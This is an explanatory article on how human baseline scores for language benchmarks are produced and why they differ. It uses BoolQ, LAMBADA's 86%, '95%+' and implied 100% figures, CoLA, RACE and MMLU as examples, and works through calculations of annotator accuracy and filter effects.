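# How human performance on language benchmarks is estimated, and why the figures differ

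## What a human baseline measures

A human baseline is the score that researchers attribute to people on a benchmark, for comparison with a model's score. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for marking the answers. Developers use benchmarks to compare language models, and a model often has to pass the human baseline before anyone calls it human-level. Many benchmarks have no human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found one in 146 papers and none in 305. Where a baseline exists, it may depend as much on how researchers ran the test as on what people can do. For example, human accuracy on LAMBADA, a test in which the reader guesses a passage's missing last word, is 86%, "95%+" or, by implication, 100%, depending on the paper.

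### From one question to a percentage

BoolQ is a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about short passages. It is part of SuperGLUE, a suite of ten language tasks whose leaderboard has placed several models above people. One BoolQ passage explains that shower gel cleans hair about as well as a moisturising shampoo and is an acceptable substitute. The benchmark's recorded answer to the question "is it bad to wash your hair with shower gel" is TRUE.

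A passage, a question and an answer make up one item. The answer that the benchmark counts as correct is called the gold label. Here the gold label looks wrong, and *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) lists the item among the errors and ambiguous cases in SuperGLUE's data. A person who reads the passage carefully and answers "no" is marked wrong.

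Accuracy is the share of items on which an answer matches the gold label. The people who supply the answers, called annotators, may be students, experts, the benchmark's own authors or crowdworkers, whom researchers hire online by the task, usually without special training. BoolQ's human baseline is 89%. Declerck and colleagues report that five crowdworkers answered each of 100 items, and the most common answer (the majority vote) counted as the human one. That answer matched the gold label on 89 items. A typical person might score lower, because a majority vote cancels out many individual mistakes. The other eleven items may have been too hard for people, or some may have had labels like the one on shower gel. Because of wrong or ambiguous labels, the highest score an honest reader can reach is seldom 100%.

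### What the number is for

In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) defend comparing AI with people in principle, because the comparison helps establish when AI can automate a task and is meaningful to policymakers and the public, who already have a sense of what people can do. Benchmark papers usually make the comparison for narrower purposes, and a figure that suits one purpose can mislead when used for another.

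Some human baselines are meant only to show that people can do the test. *StateSight* (2026) presents a benchmark of spatial puzzles for models that take images as well as text. It tested 60 items on a convenience sample of thirty adults, meaning people who were easy to recruit. The paper states that the sample tests whether the benchmark is interpretable and does not estimate the ability of the population. A small group is enough for that purpose, because if several careful people reach the gold label on an item, the wording is probably clear and the label probably sound, whatever the average score. The paper also classifies each item by the share of participants who solved it, counting an item as easy for humans if at least 80% did and hard if fewer than 70% did.

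Other researchers want to know how much models can still improve. They need to estimate the highest achievable score, which can be well above an ordinary human average. Each item in the Children's Book Test, for example, consists of twenty sentences from a story, a further sentence with a word missing, and ten candidate words. The published human score was 81.6%. *Embracing data abundance* (Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst, 2016) reports that a group of models scored 83.7% on items where the missing word was a common noun, so no improvement would have been possible if the published human score were the maximum. The researchers then gave 50 common-noun items that the models had missed to people from their own laboratory, none of them native English speakers, who answered 82% correctly. On 50 missed items where the missing word was a name, people answered 66% correctly. The researchers estimated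 that a system that was right whenever either the models or the people were right would score over 96% on common nouns.

The 81.6% was therefore a poor guide to how much machines could still improve, though it may have been a fair measure of ordinary readers. The laboratory's volunteers had unlimited time and a strong incentive to try hard, because they knew a machine had failed on every question they saw. Since the study used only those questions, it produced no overall human score to compare with the 81.6%.

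A claim that a model has reached human level asks more of the number. It needs a reference group, the people for whose performance the baseline should stand, and it needs some idea of how widely that group varies. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared people with language models at deciding whether "they" is singular or plural in a given text. The most accurate participant of all was a person. Several models took the next places, ahead of all 72 of the other human annotators. A writer who takes the best person as the mark will report that models fall short, and a writer who takes the average person will report that they are ahead, from the same table of results. (The comparison has another weakness: every model answered the whole dataset and no person did.)

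Romero and colleagues object that most reference groups are whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or an online crowd. They propose placing each item on a scale by the share *p* of the world's population that could answer it, with difficulty defined as −log *p* to a chosen base. With base 10, an item that one person in a hundred can solve sits at level 2. The scale gives "human level" a definite meaning, but its weak point is the estimate of *p*. Nobody has tested a sample of the whole world, so the researchers ask a language model to extrapolate from the groups for which data exist.

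### Where the figures come from

A human figure can come about in at least seven ways.

- It can follow from how the authors built the dataset: if they kept only items that people had already solved, or only prompts that seemed straightforward for people, as Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) did for *Humanity's First Exam*, a reader may infer a human score near 100%.
- One person can solve a sample, or several people can each solve a separate one, as when five graduate students took 50 questions apiece for *AffToM* (2026), a test of reasoning about feelings in video scenes, and got 222 of the 250 right.
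- A paid crowd can take the test online, like the 480 native speakers, 40 for each language, whom the team behind *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (2026) recruited through the platform Prolific.
- A panel of experts can take it, as three annotators at PhD level in cell biology did for *OmniVCBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about figures from biology papers.
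- Agreement between annotators can stand in for a score, as in the reading test SQuAD1.1, whose authors treated one worker's answer as the human prediction and the other workers' answers as the gold labels.
- Exam records can supply a percentile (a rank among past candidates) or an average, such as the 87.7% that *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) drew from online courses on shipping hazardous cargo.
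- A writer can state a number with no test behind it, and Declerck and colleagues complain that researchers on language often estimate the baseline "naively or vaguely".

These figures are not equally good evidence. OmniVCBench's three experts answered the same 300 questions and scored 55.3%, 71.3% and 74.7%. The lowest scorer left 17 questions blank, which counted as errors, but excluding them only raises the score to about 59%. Either the average of 67% or the highest score could appear in a chart as expert performance. AffToM's figure of 88.8% can't show how much people's scores varied on the same questions, because each question received only one answer. For the same reason, a hard question can't be distinguished from a careless mistake. The students did first answer 30 shared questions, and no two of them differed on more than three, so they understood the task in much the same way.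 SQuAD1.1's figure measures how consistently workers answered, and Declerck and colleagues think it probably understates human performance because it scores one arbitrary worker against the others.

The shipping figure, 87.7%, has a different limit in that it doesn't estimate how well people do the job. The test-takers answered from memory, whereas someone handling real cargo would look the rule up, and according to the paper, anything short of 100% in operation is a regulatory failure. The candidates also ranged from newcomers to experienced practitioners, and they took the test straight after seeing the course material. The figure is still a reasonable baseline for a model that also answers from memory.

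Human baselines are harder to interpret when a comparison spans several benchmarks, because each benchmark may define its baseline differently. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on visual reasoning in games and puzzles, uses the term "human reference" for four different measures, each from a different benchmark. For ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, the reference on each level is the upper-median number of actions among first-time players who completed it, which excludes players who didn't finish. For GameWorld, it is the performance of one novice, a graduate student in computer science. For AI GameStore, it is the median score of the Prolific recruits who played each game. For Baby Vision, it is a weighted mean of the accuracy of 16 adults with university degrees on two types of puzzle.

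Having no baseline may be better than having a bad one, provided the authors say they have none. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, asks developers who have no human baseline to explain why and to offer another way to interpret the score, such as earlier models' results or expert judgement.

### Guessing letters and missing words

People took tests like these before there were language models to compare them with. In the experiments in Claude Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the subject guessed the first letter of an unfamiliar passage, with the space counting as a twenty-seventh letter. The experimenter confirmed the guess or gave the right letter, and the subject went on to the next one with the text so far written down. In Shannon's printed example, the subject guessed 89 of 129 letters (69%) correctly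 and made most of the errors at the beginnings of words and syllables. In a variant, the subject kept guessing each letter until they got it right. Of 102 letters, 79 took one guess, 8 took two, and 8 took more than five.

Shannon wanted to measure the entropy of English, which is the average number of binary digits needed per letter under the most efficient coding. The easier a text is to predict, the lower its entropy. Shannon showed that if *q*ᵢ is the share of letters the subject gets right on guess number *i*, and the subject is a perfect guesser, the entropy lies between Σ *i*(*q*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ₊₁) log₂ *i* and −Σ *q*ᵢ log₂ *q*ᵢ. Both bounds are zero if every first guess is right, and log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits, if the successes are spread evenly over all 27 possible guesses. With 100 letters of preceding text, Shannon's subject was right on the first guess 80 times out of 100, and the bounds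 were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. The lower bound depends on perfect guessing, which people do not achieve, but Shannon judged from rough calculations that the error did no harm.

Scores already depended on the set-up in Shannon's experiments. He describes the 102-letter result as typical of "a good subject" with ordinary literary English, and says that newspaper writing, scientific work and poetry generally gave somewhat poorer results. In the experiment he used to estimate bounds on the entropy of English, the subject could also consult a dictionary and tables of letter frequencies.

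Two years later Wilson Taylor applied the game to words instead of letters. In his cloze procedure, the experimenter deletes words from a passage, readers fill in the blanks, and the score is the share of words they restore. Taylor's 1953 paper, subtitled "a new tool for measuring readability", used this score to grade the passage. The more words readers restored, the easier the text was considered to be.

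Shannon and Taylor used people to measure text. Once machines could play the same games, the human result became a target for them, though nobody had designed it for that purpose. *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* reports that by 1996 a statistical model had reached 1.22 bits per character, inside Shannon's range, but that it was unclear whether the problem was solved, because "the uncertainty lies not in the models, but in the human benchmark."

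Cloze items have since become common in benchmarks, partly because, as Bajgar and colleagues note, a program can generate them from any suitable text in almost unlimited numbers. The gold label is the word in the original text, so no one has to annotate the items, but a reader who supplies a sensible synonym may be marked wrong. The human score also depends heavily on how much text the reader sees. On the Children's Book Test, people restored 52.0% of missing names from the sentence alone and 81.6% when they also saw the twenty preceding sentences.

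### The five choices in a protocol

An annotator protocol is everything the researchers fix about how people take the test. It consists of five choices, which BoolQ's human baseline of 89% illustrates below in the order a researcher makes them.

A human baseline measures how well a particular group of people did with particular instructions and under particular conditions. SuperGLUE hired crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, and admitted only those who did at least as well as the median worker in a practice round, so the baseline describes the better half of the crowd. The instructions include any training, and these workers had written guidelines and 30 example items for practice. The conditions are the time allowed, the pay and the outside help that annotators may use. SuperGLUE paid $23.75 an hour, while the human figure for another task in the same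 suite came from a different team, whose workers earned $3.60 an hour.

Aggregation turns many answers into one figure. BoolQ reports the majority vote of five workers, but it could have reported the average of their individual scores or the best worker's score. The last choice is scoring, which determines what counts as correct. Under exact match, only the gold answer counts, so a word-guessing test marks even a close synonym wrong. A yes-or-no test avoids this problem, but its gold labels can be wrong, and five workers who all read the shower-gel passage correctly would add one error to the human score.

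## Where the 86% figure for LAMBADA comes from

The 86% figure for LAMBADA comes from one person who read 100 passages and correctly guessed the last word of 86. The 100% figure is an inference from the filter that every passage had to pass to be included in the dataset, and the "95%+" figure appeared in a table without a source.

### One passage and its missing word

Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016) designed the test in *The LAMBADA dataset* so that a language model could not pass it by using only the sentence it was completing. They took passages from novels and removed the last word of each.

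In one passage, a woman tells a man that she thought she was going to lose the baby. He says that he was scared too, and when she seems surprised, he asks why. She replies, "This baby wasn't exactly planned for." The passage ends with his answer, "Do you honestly think that I would want you to have a", and the missing word is "miscarriage". From the last sentence alone, a reader could guess "dog", "drink" or many other nouns, but the earlier lines rule out nearly all of them. Paperno and colleagues point out that the article "a" also rules out "abortion", which would need "an".

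LAMBADA uses exact match, so "termination" would be marked wrong. The LAMBADA paper considered accepting synonyms and other plausible endings but decided against it because several more people would have had to judge which alternatives fitted each passage, and the workers were reading over 200,000 passages.

The novels are unpublished and come from a collection called the BookCorpus, which the authors chose partly because knowledge of famous books or the news would help little. The average passage has 4.6 sentences of context and one final sentence, about 75 words and punctuation marks in all. The finished dataset has 10,022 passages, split into a development set of 4,869 for tuning models and a test set of 5,153.

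### How a passage got into the dataset

The researchers first filtered the passages with four language models: three small neural networks and a 4-gram model, which predicts a word from the three before it. They dropped a passage if any of the four models gave the right word a probability of 0.00175 (about 1 in 570) or more. They reasoned that a word these models could predict was probably guessable from the last few words alone, and dropping such passages early saved the cost of showing them to people.

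Crowdworkers on a service called CrowdFlower then judged a random sample of the remaining passages. One worker read the whole passage and guessed the last word. If the guess was right, another worker did the same. If that guess was also right, up to ten more people, none of whom had seen the whole passage, tried to guess the word from the last sentence alone, with three guesses each. The passage entered the dataset only if all of them failed.

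| Readers | What they saw | Guesses each | Passages discarded | Passages left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | Whole passage | 1 | 84–86% | about 15% |
| Second reader | Whole passage | 1 | 6–7% | about 8.5% |
| Up to ten more | Last sentence only | 3 | 3–5% | about 4% |

All the percentages are shares of the passages that the first readers saw. About one passage in 25 made it into the dataset. Workers earned $0.22 for a page of ten whole passages, or 2.2 cents a passage, and $0.15 for a page of twenty single sentences. Each passage in the dataset cost $1.24 on average, mostly because the authors also paid for the many that failed.

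The 84–86% in the table is the share of passages discarded at the first reader, not the 86% human accuracy. A crowdworker who saw the whole passage guessed the last word only about 15% of the time.

The authors added the second reader after a pilot study. With only one reader, the surviving passages ranged from obvious to fairly difficult, and some had got through because the reader was "especially able or lucky". More readers at that stage might have improved the filter further, but the authors could not afford them.

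The filter also changed the kind of passage in the dataset. In more than 80% of LAMBADA passages, the missing word appears earlier in the passage, compared with less than 15% of the passages the workers started from. Names make up 48% of the missing words. Direct speech appears in 71% of the final passages, up from 61% of the starting ones. Anyone who reads a few dozen LAMBADA passages could notice that the answer is usually a word already in the passage, and often a character's name. Knowing this helps, but it isn't enough by itself, since picking a random capitalised word from the passage is right only 7.3% of the time.

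### Why two correct readers do not make 100%

Paperno and colleagues reported no human accuracy for the finished dataset, but they wrote that people can precisely predict the missing words. *The LAMBADA Dataset* (Pezzelle, 2025), a retrospective by one of the original authors, still describes the guess as easy for people who see the broad context. Two people solved each passage in the dataset, so a reader of these papers might well conclude that human accuracy is 100%.

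The conclusion doesn't follow, because the filter removed every passage on which either reader failed. If two people called coin tosses and an organiser kept only the tosses both called correctly, both would have a perfect record on those, but a third person would call about half of them correctly.

Some LAMBADA passages are easier than others, and the easy ones are more likely to survive, but luck also plays a part. Suppose there are 1,000 passages, of which 100 are easy enough for nine readers in ten to guess, and 900 are so hard that only one reader in ten would. The first reader guesses about 90 of the easy passages and 90 of the hard ones. The second reader guesses 81 of those easy ones and 9 of the hard ones, which leaves 90 passages. A third reader would then guess about 73 of the 81 and one of the 9, scoring 82% on passages that the first two readers had all guessed correctly.

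The third reader's shortfall from 100% depends on how many hard passages there were at the start and how hard they were. The first reader failed on 85% of the passages in LAMBADA's starting pool, so there were many chances for lucky guesses.

### OpenAI's "95%+"

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word of web pages, in *Better language models and their implications*. The announcement includes a table of results with a column headed "Human". For LAMBADA, the table lists human accuracy as "95%+", GPT-2's as 63.24% and the previous record as 59.23%. It does not identify the humans, and no footnote gives a source.

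The table also lists a human perplexity of "~1–2", against 8.6 for GPT-2. Perplexity measures how much probability a predictor gave to the right words. It equals 2 to the power *L*, where *L* is the average, over all items, of −log₂ of the probability given to the right word. A predictor that always gives the right word a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. The lowest possible value is 1, which requires giving the right word a probability of 1 every time.

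LAMBADA's workers wrote down words and never gave probabilities, so nobody could have calculated a human perplexity from their answers. Human perplexity is hard to measure in any case, because nobody can state a probability for each of some 50,000 possible continuations. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had to estimate it indirectly for ordinary web text, by asking people how likely one candidate was compared with another. They note that OpenAI cited no source for the LAMBADA perplexity, and think it was probably an educated guess based on how the dataset was built. The accuracy in the same column, which their remark doesn't cover, has no source either and may have the same origin.

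The two numbers are at least consistent with each other. Suppose a reader's first guess is right 95% of the time, and the reader gives it a probability of 95% and spreads the remaining 5% evenly over a thousand other words, which include the right one whenever the first guess is wrong. That reader's perplexity would be about 1.7, according to a calculation made for this reference. A reader who is right 86% of the time and spreads the remaining 14% in the same way would have a perplexity of about 3.9. So whoever wrote "~1–2" was probably thinking of people who almost always guess the right word.

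Other entries in the column are also higher than published human scores. For missing names in the Children's Book Test, the table lists a human score of 92%, but the published score was 81.6%. For common nouns it lists 96%, which is close to what Bajgar and colleagues estimated for their models and volunteers combined. If the 96% came from that work, it is an estimate of the highest achievable score. OpenAI may have wanted the column to show how much room for improvement was left, and a high figure is reasonable for that purpose, but the "95%+" for LAMBADA is not based on a test of people.

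### One reader and 100 passages

Of the three figures, only the 86% comes from testing a person on the finished dataset. In *Broad Context Language Modeling as Reading Comprehension* (2017), Chu, Wang and colleagues trained models to answer LAMBADA items by choosing a word from the passage. Their best model reached 49.0%, and they wanted a human score to compare it with. One annotator, a native English speaker, tried to guess the hidden last word of 100 random passages from the development set and got 86 right.

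Chu and colleagues say little else about the protocol. They do not mention a time limit, practice items or pay, or say whether the annotator was one of the authors. They describe the 86% as an estimate of how often a third person would agree with the two who had already guessed the word, and they note in their results that it comes from 100 passages, which leaves several points of sampling error in either direction. Later papers tend to omit these qualifications. Cheng and Erk (2020), in *Attending to Entities for Better Text Understanding*, first say that human performance is "above 80%" and later call it 86%, crediting Chu and colleagues, without mentioning that it was one person's score.

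The annotator got 79 of the 87 items (91%) right when the answer had already appeared in the passage, but only 7 of the other 13 (54%). Chu and colleagues also labelled each passage with the kinds of understanding it seemed to require. The annotator got every item right where the passage mentioned only one possible name, or where it was enough to keep track of who was speaking. On the 24 items that called for outside knowledge, such as that explosions make a noise, the score was 88%. The score was lowest, at 72%, on the 18 items where the answer refers back to something mentioned earlier, which the researchers considered fairly simple. One possible reason is that such passages often contain several things the last word could refer to, or several words for the same thing, and exact match accepts only one word.

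The same person also guessed the last words of 100 passages from a control set, which Paperno and colleagues had drawn from the same novels without filtering, and got 36 right. The drop from 86% to 36% shows how much of LAMBADA's human accuracy comes from the selection of passages. People find it hard to predict the next word of ordinary text. When Shlegeris and colleagues had 60 people guess the next token (a word or a piece of one) in web pages, the guesses were right 29% of the time.

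Chu's annotator scored 36% and LAMBADA's first readers scored 15%, but they read different passages. Those first readers, who were crowdworkers, never saw the passages that were easy for the four language models, whereas the control set still contained them. One of the models that Paperno and colleagues tested guessed 21.9% of the control words, while none reached 1% on LAMBADA. The annotator may have been better than the crowdworkers, but we can't tell from these two scores by how much.

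### Correcting for the mix of passages

Chu's sample happened to contain slightly too many easy items. The answer had already appeared in 87 of the 100 passages, while the researchers put the share in the whole dataset at 83%. Weighting the annotator's two scores by the shares in the whole dataset corrects for this. The calculation is this reference's own:

0.83 × (79/87) + 0.17 × (7/13) ≈ 0.845

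That lowers the 86% to about 84.5%. Cheng and Erk counted the share separately for the development set (82.4%) and the test set (81.7%), which would give 84.3% and 84.0%.

The correction is small, and its second term depends on only 13 passages. If the annotator had guessed one more of them correctly, the result would have been 85.8%, so there is little reason to replace 86% with 84.5% in a chart. The calculation does show that the choice of passages did not distort the figure much. If 86% is a poor estimate of human accuracy, the more likely reason is that it describes only one reader.

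### What a third crowdworker would have scored

LAMBADA's discard rates give some evidence about a much larger group of people. About 15% of passages got past the first reader, and about 8.5% got past both. So when the first reader had guessed the word, the second also guessed it about 57% of the time (8.5 ÷ 15). This is far below 86%, and although Paperno and colleagues do not report it, it follows from their discard rates.

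A third reader should do better than 57%, because the second reader removed many of the passages that the first had guessed by luck. Another calculation made for this reference can estimate how much better. Let *p* be the share of crowdworkers who would guess the last word of a given passage, which is close to 1 if the word is obvious and close to 0 if it is almost impossible to guess. If each reader is picked at random from the same crowd, the average of *p* over all the passages is 0.15, and the average of *p*² is 0.085. The third reader's expected score is the average of *p*³ divided by the average of *p*².

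The discard rates do not give the average of *p*³, so the calculation needs an assumption about how *p* varies from passage to passage. A common choice for a quantity between 0 and 1 is the beta distribution, a family of curves whose shape depends on two numbers, *a* and *b*. It has a convenient property here, which is that the expected success rates of successive readers follow a simple pattern:

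- the first reader succeeds with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is 0.15
- after one success, the next reader succeeds with probability (*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 1), which is 0.57
- after two successes, the next reader succeeds with probability (*a* + 2)/(*a* + *b* + 2)

The first two lines give *a* ≈ 0.16 and *b* ≈ 0.88, and the last line comes to about 0.71, so a third crowdworker would have guessed about 71% of the passages that two others had already guessed. The paper gives its discard rates as ranges, and using the extremes of those ranges gives estimates from 65% to 76%.

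The beta assumption matters more than the ranges do. With *a* and *b* at these values, nearly half of all passages would be guessed by fewer than one worker in a hundred. That seems plausible for random passages from novels, but nobody has checked it. Without an assumption about the shape, the two averages only place the third reader's chance of guessing correctly between 57% and 94%. It is 57% if some passages are impossible and readers have the same 57% chance on all the others. It is 94% if about 8% of passages are obvious to everyone and readers have about a 1-in-13 chance on each of the rest.

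The calculation also leaves out the last step of the filter, in which up to ten people tried to guess the word from the final sentence alone. That step removed 3–5% of the starting passages, roughly half of those that two readers had passed. A word that people can guess from one sentence is probably easier to guess from the whole passage, so the step likely removed some of the easiest items. An average crowdworker's score on the finished dataset might therefore be lower than 71%.

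Inattentive workers have the opposite effect. The 71% describes the average worker, including any who skimmed or typed whatever came to mind at 2.2 cents a passage. If a quarter of the guesses came from people who weren't really trying and were never right, the other workers were better than the raw rates suggest, and the same calculation puts an attentive third reader at about 86%, the same as Chu's annotator. There is no evidence that the true share was a quarter, but the example shows that both figures could be correct, 71% for the crowd that built LAMBADA and 86% for a person who concentrates.

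A careful reader of the finished dataset has another advantage over the first readers, who mostly saw passages whose missing word nobody could have guessed. The first readers had no reason to search the text for the answer, because it appeared there less than 15% of the time. Someone reading LAMBADA can assume that every item has a findable answer, and will soon learn that it is usually a word from the passage. Chu's annotator presumably knew how the dataset had been built and could use that knowledge, deliberately or not.

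### A similar test in Chinese

Ge, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Chinese WPLC*, built a Chinese dataset on the same plan as LAMBADA. They took passages from over 69,000 novels, removed those that language models could easily complete, and kept a passage only if crowdworkers guessed the last word from the whole text and three others failed with the last sentence alone. They then hired four new crowdworkers to guess the last words of 1,000 of the finished passages, a step that was not taken for LAMBADA.

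The new workers guessed the missing word correctly 57.3% of the time on their first try and 66.4% within three tries, even though they knew how many characters it had. If Ge and colleagues had inferred human accuracy from their filter, they would have reported 100%, and the best model they tested, at 12.1%, would have appeared to be 88 points behind people instead of 45.

The result doesn't transfer directly to LAMBADA, because the Chinese passages are probably harder. Ge and colleagues filtered with stronger language models and dropped any passage whose last word was among a model's top five predictions. Names make up only 6.7% of the missing words, against 48% in LAMBADA, and the answer appears earlier in the passage in about 64% of cases, a lower share than in LAMBADA. That lower share explains only part of the gap. If Chu's annotator had faced a LAMBADA with the same 64% share, the expected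 score would still have been about 77%. Some of the remaining difference probably comes from testing four paid workers instead of one volunteer who may have been an expert, but the two studies differ in too many ways to say how much.

A limited search found no later test of people on LAMBADA or its translations. It also didn't find the instructions given to the original workers, which Paperno and colleagues left out of their paper. It would be useful to know, for example, whether anyone told the workers that the missing word might already be in the passage. Paying twenty new readers to guess the missing word in 500 passages each would give a better estimate of human accuracy on LAMBADA, and would cost $220 at the original rate of 2.2 cents a passage.

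## Choosing whose performance to estimate

The 86% and 71% estimates for LAMBADA describe different readers, and anyone who runs a baseline first has to decide whose performance to estimate. The table lists five common reference groups and what a researcher could claim about a model that beats each one.

| Reference group | What the claim would be |
|---|---|
| Average adults | The model does better than most people would |
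| Motivated crowdworkers | It does better than attentive people who are new to the task |
| Trained annotators | It applies the benchmark's rules better than people who have practised them |
| Specialists | It does better on these questions than people who work in the field |
| Best individual | It does better than anyone the researchers tested |

"Average adult" also needs a definition. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. The proposal leaves out children and people with less schooling because real-world tasks draw on knowledge that people usually acquire through formal education. This restriction probably raises the baseline, so a model could score below the median of this sample but above the median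 of all adults.

Burnell and colleagues would then report what percentage of the sample a system outperforms in each of ten areas, such as memory and reasoning. A system above the median in all ten would match at least half the sample, and one at the 99th percentile would match almost everyone in it. Estimating the 99th percentile requires a much larger sample than estimating the median, because with 100 people it depends on the one or two best scorers.

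Comparing a model with the best individual is harder still. Burnell and colleagues note that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. One reason is that the best score tends to rise with the number of people tested. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution with an average of 40% and a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of 5 people would then score about 52% on average, the best of 20 about 59% and the best of 100 about 65%, according to a calculation made for this report. The problem is smaller in chess. Declerck and colleagues contrast language benchmarks with the match between IBM's Deep Blue and Garry Kasparov. By the time of that match, years of tournaments had shown who the strongest players were.

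Researchers need to choose which group's performance to estimate before they recruit, because the choice determines where they look for people, how they screen them and how many they test. A team that has tested 19 chemists can't use their answers to estimate how an average adult would have done. Choosing afterwards also lets researchers pick whichever score best supports what they want to claim about the model.

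### Linguists and crowdworkers on CoLA

CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, is one of the few tests that two different groups have taken. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018), in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, collected 10,657 English example sentences from linguistics textbooks and papers. The task is to say whether each sentence is acceptable ("They can sing") or not ("many evidence was provided"). The gold label is normally the judgement of the linguist who published the sentence.

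About 70% of the sentences are acceptable, so a person who approved every one would have an accuracy of about 70% without judging anything. For this reason CoLA uses the Matthews correlation, which measures how closely two sets of yes-or-no answers go together. It is 1 if they always agree, −1 if they always disagree, and 0 on average if they are unrelated. The formula is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

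where TP is the number of acceptable sentences that the annotator approves, TN the number of unacceptable ones that the annotator rejects, FP the number of unacceptable ones approved and FN the number of acceptable ones rejected. Suppose that 140 of 200 sentences are acceptable, and an annotator approves 122 of them and rejects 52 of the other 60. The annotator's accuracy is 87%, but the Matthews correlation is only about 0.71. Papers often multiply it by 100.

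Warstadt and colleagues gave 200 sentences to five doctoral students in linguistics, all native speakers of English. The students' majority vote had a Matthews correlation of 71.3. In *Human vs. Muppet* (2019), Nangia and Bowman hired crowdworkers for the same task, and the majority vote of five workers scored 66.4. They believe the students scored higher because of their linguistics training.

That explanation is plausible, but the two groups judged different sentences. The students judged 200 from CoLA's development data, half of them from publications that supplied no training sentences, while the crowdworkers judged a random sample of up to 500 from the test data. With samples of this size, the standard error of the difference is roughly six points, according to another calculation made for this reference, so the choice of sentences could easily account for the 4.9-point gap. Measuring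 the effect of expertise would require both groups to judge the same sentences.

Both figures are also majority votes, so neither is the score of a typical individual. The students' individual scores averaged 69.7. The 3.3-point difference between that average and the crowdworkers' 66.4 does not measure the effect of expertise, because 66.4 is the score of a majority vote.

Even if the gap is real, it isn't obvious which group is the right one. Warstadt and colleagues say native speakers have linguistic competence without formal training in grammar, which suggests testing ordinary speakers. They chose linguists to get an approximate upper bound for machines and to check whether other people would reproduce the published judgements. Linguistics students suit those purposes, though some may have known the textbooks the sentences came from. For a claim about ordinary speakers, the crowdworkers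 are the better group. The choice made a visible difference in 2019, when the leading model scored 65.4 on CoLA, one point behind the crowdworkers and almost six behind the linguists.

### RACE and MMLU

The gap is much wider on some other benchmarks, partly because the higher figure didn't come from people taking the test. RACE is a reading test of nearly 100,000 multiple-choice questions, which teachers in China wrote for English exams for pupils aged 12 to 18. In *RACE*, Lai, Xie and colleagues (2017) had two crowdworkers answer each of 500 questions. They got 85.1% right on the middle-school exams and 69.4% on the high-school exams. The overall figure of 73.3% gives more weight to the high-school exams because they supply most of the dataset.

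Lai and colleagues doubted that every worker had read the long passages carefully. To find what they call the ceiling of human performance, they went through questions themselves and found that 94.5% were unambiguous and had a correct answer. This figure estimates the share of questions that are sound, not how often real people make mistakes on them. It equals a human score only if the person never makes a mistake on a sound question.

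According to Declerck and colleagues, by 2023 the best system on the RACE leaderboard was almost 20 points above the human baseline. They must mean the crowdworkers' 73.3%, since a score 20 points above the 94.5% ceiling would exceed 100%. The system therefore scored about 93%, far above the crowdworkers but slightly below the ceiling, so whether it counts as superhuman depends on which figure is used. Neither human figure describes the pupils for whom the teachers wrote the exams, who would be the natural reference group for a claim about school-level English.

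MMLU is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice material for professional exams. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reports that crowdworkers without special knowledge scored 34.5%, compared with 25% for random guessing, and estimates expert accuracy at about 89.8%.

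Hendrycks and colleagues arrived at the 89.8% by combining estimates for different exams, and nobody sat the whole test. Where they could find score records for the real exams on which the questions were based, they used the 95th-percentile score, which only one candidate in twenty exceeds. For the US medical licensing exams, that score was about 87%, and they used it as the expert figure for the professional medicine questions. Where they had no such record, they made what they call an educated guess. In explaining their method, they don't say how many of the 57 subjects rely on guesses.

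An "expert" in this estimate is a top exam candidate who has recently revised, which is a higher standard than an ordinary practitioner might meet. The estimate also assumes a different candidate for each subject, so a model that scores 89.8% matches a hypothetical group in which a top medical candidate answers the medical questions, a top law candidate answers the legal ones, and so on. A single person is unlikely to score close to 89.8% across all the subjects.

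If people either know an answer or pick one of the four options at random, the crowdworkers' score of 34.5% means they knew only about 13% of the answers, compared with 86% for the hypothetical experts. The largest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored 43.9% in 2020, nine points above the crowdworkers and 46 points below the experts. A claim at that point that models had passed "humans" on MMLU would have been true of the crowdworkers, but would have told readers very little without specifying which humans.

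### Matching specialists to questions

Specialists' scores reflect their expertise only if the questions come from their own field. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* (Mirza, Alampara and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 19 volunteers with experience in chemistry on a set of 236 questions from across the subject. The volunteers saw the questions in random order and couldn't skip any. Of the 16 who described their background, 13 were doctoral students with a master's degree and only two were beyond their first postdoctoral position.

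Mirza and colleagues report the worst, average and best volunteer scores, so readers can choose the comparison they need. OpenAI's o1-preview model got almost twice as many questions right as the best volunteer. But even the best of these 19 chemists was one person answering questions from many branches of chemistry. The effect of this breadth is clearest on questions from a German certification exam on the rules for selling dangerous chemicals. The chemists got 3% right, and GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, got 71%. The volunteers had presumably never studied for the exam. Knowing chemistry doesn't mean knowing chemical regulations, so their score would be a poor guide to how a safety officer would do.

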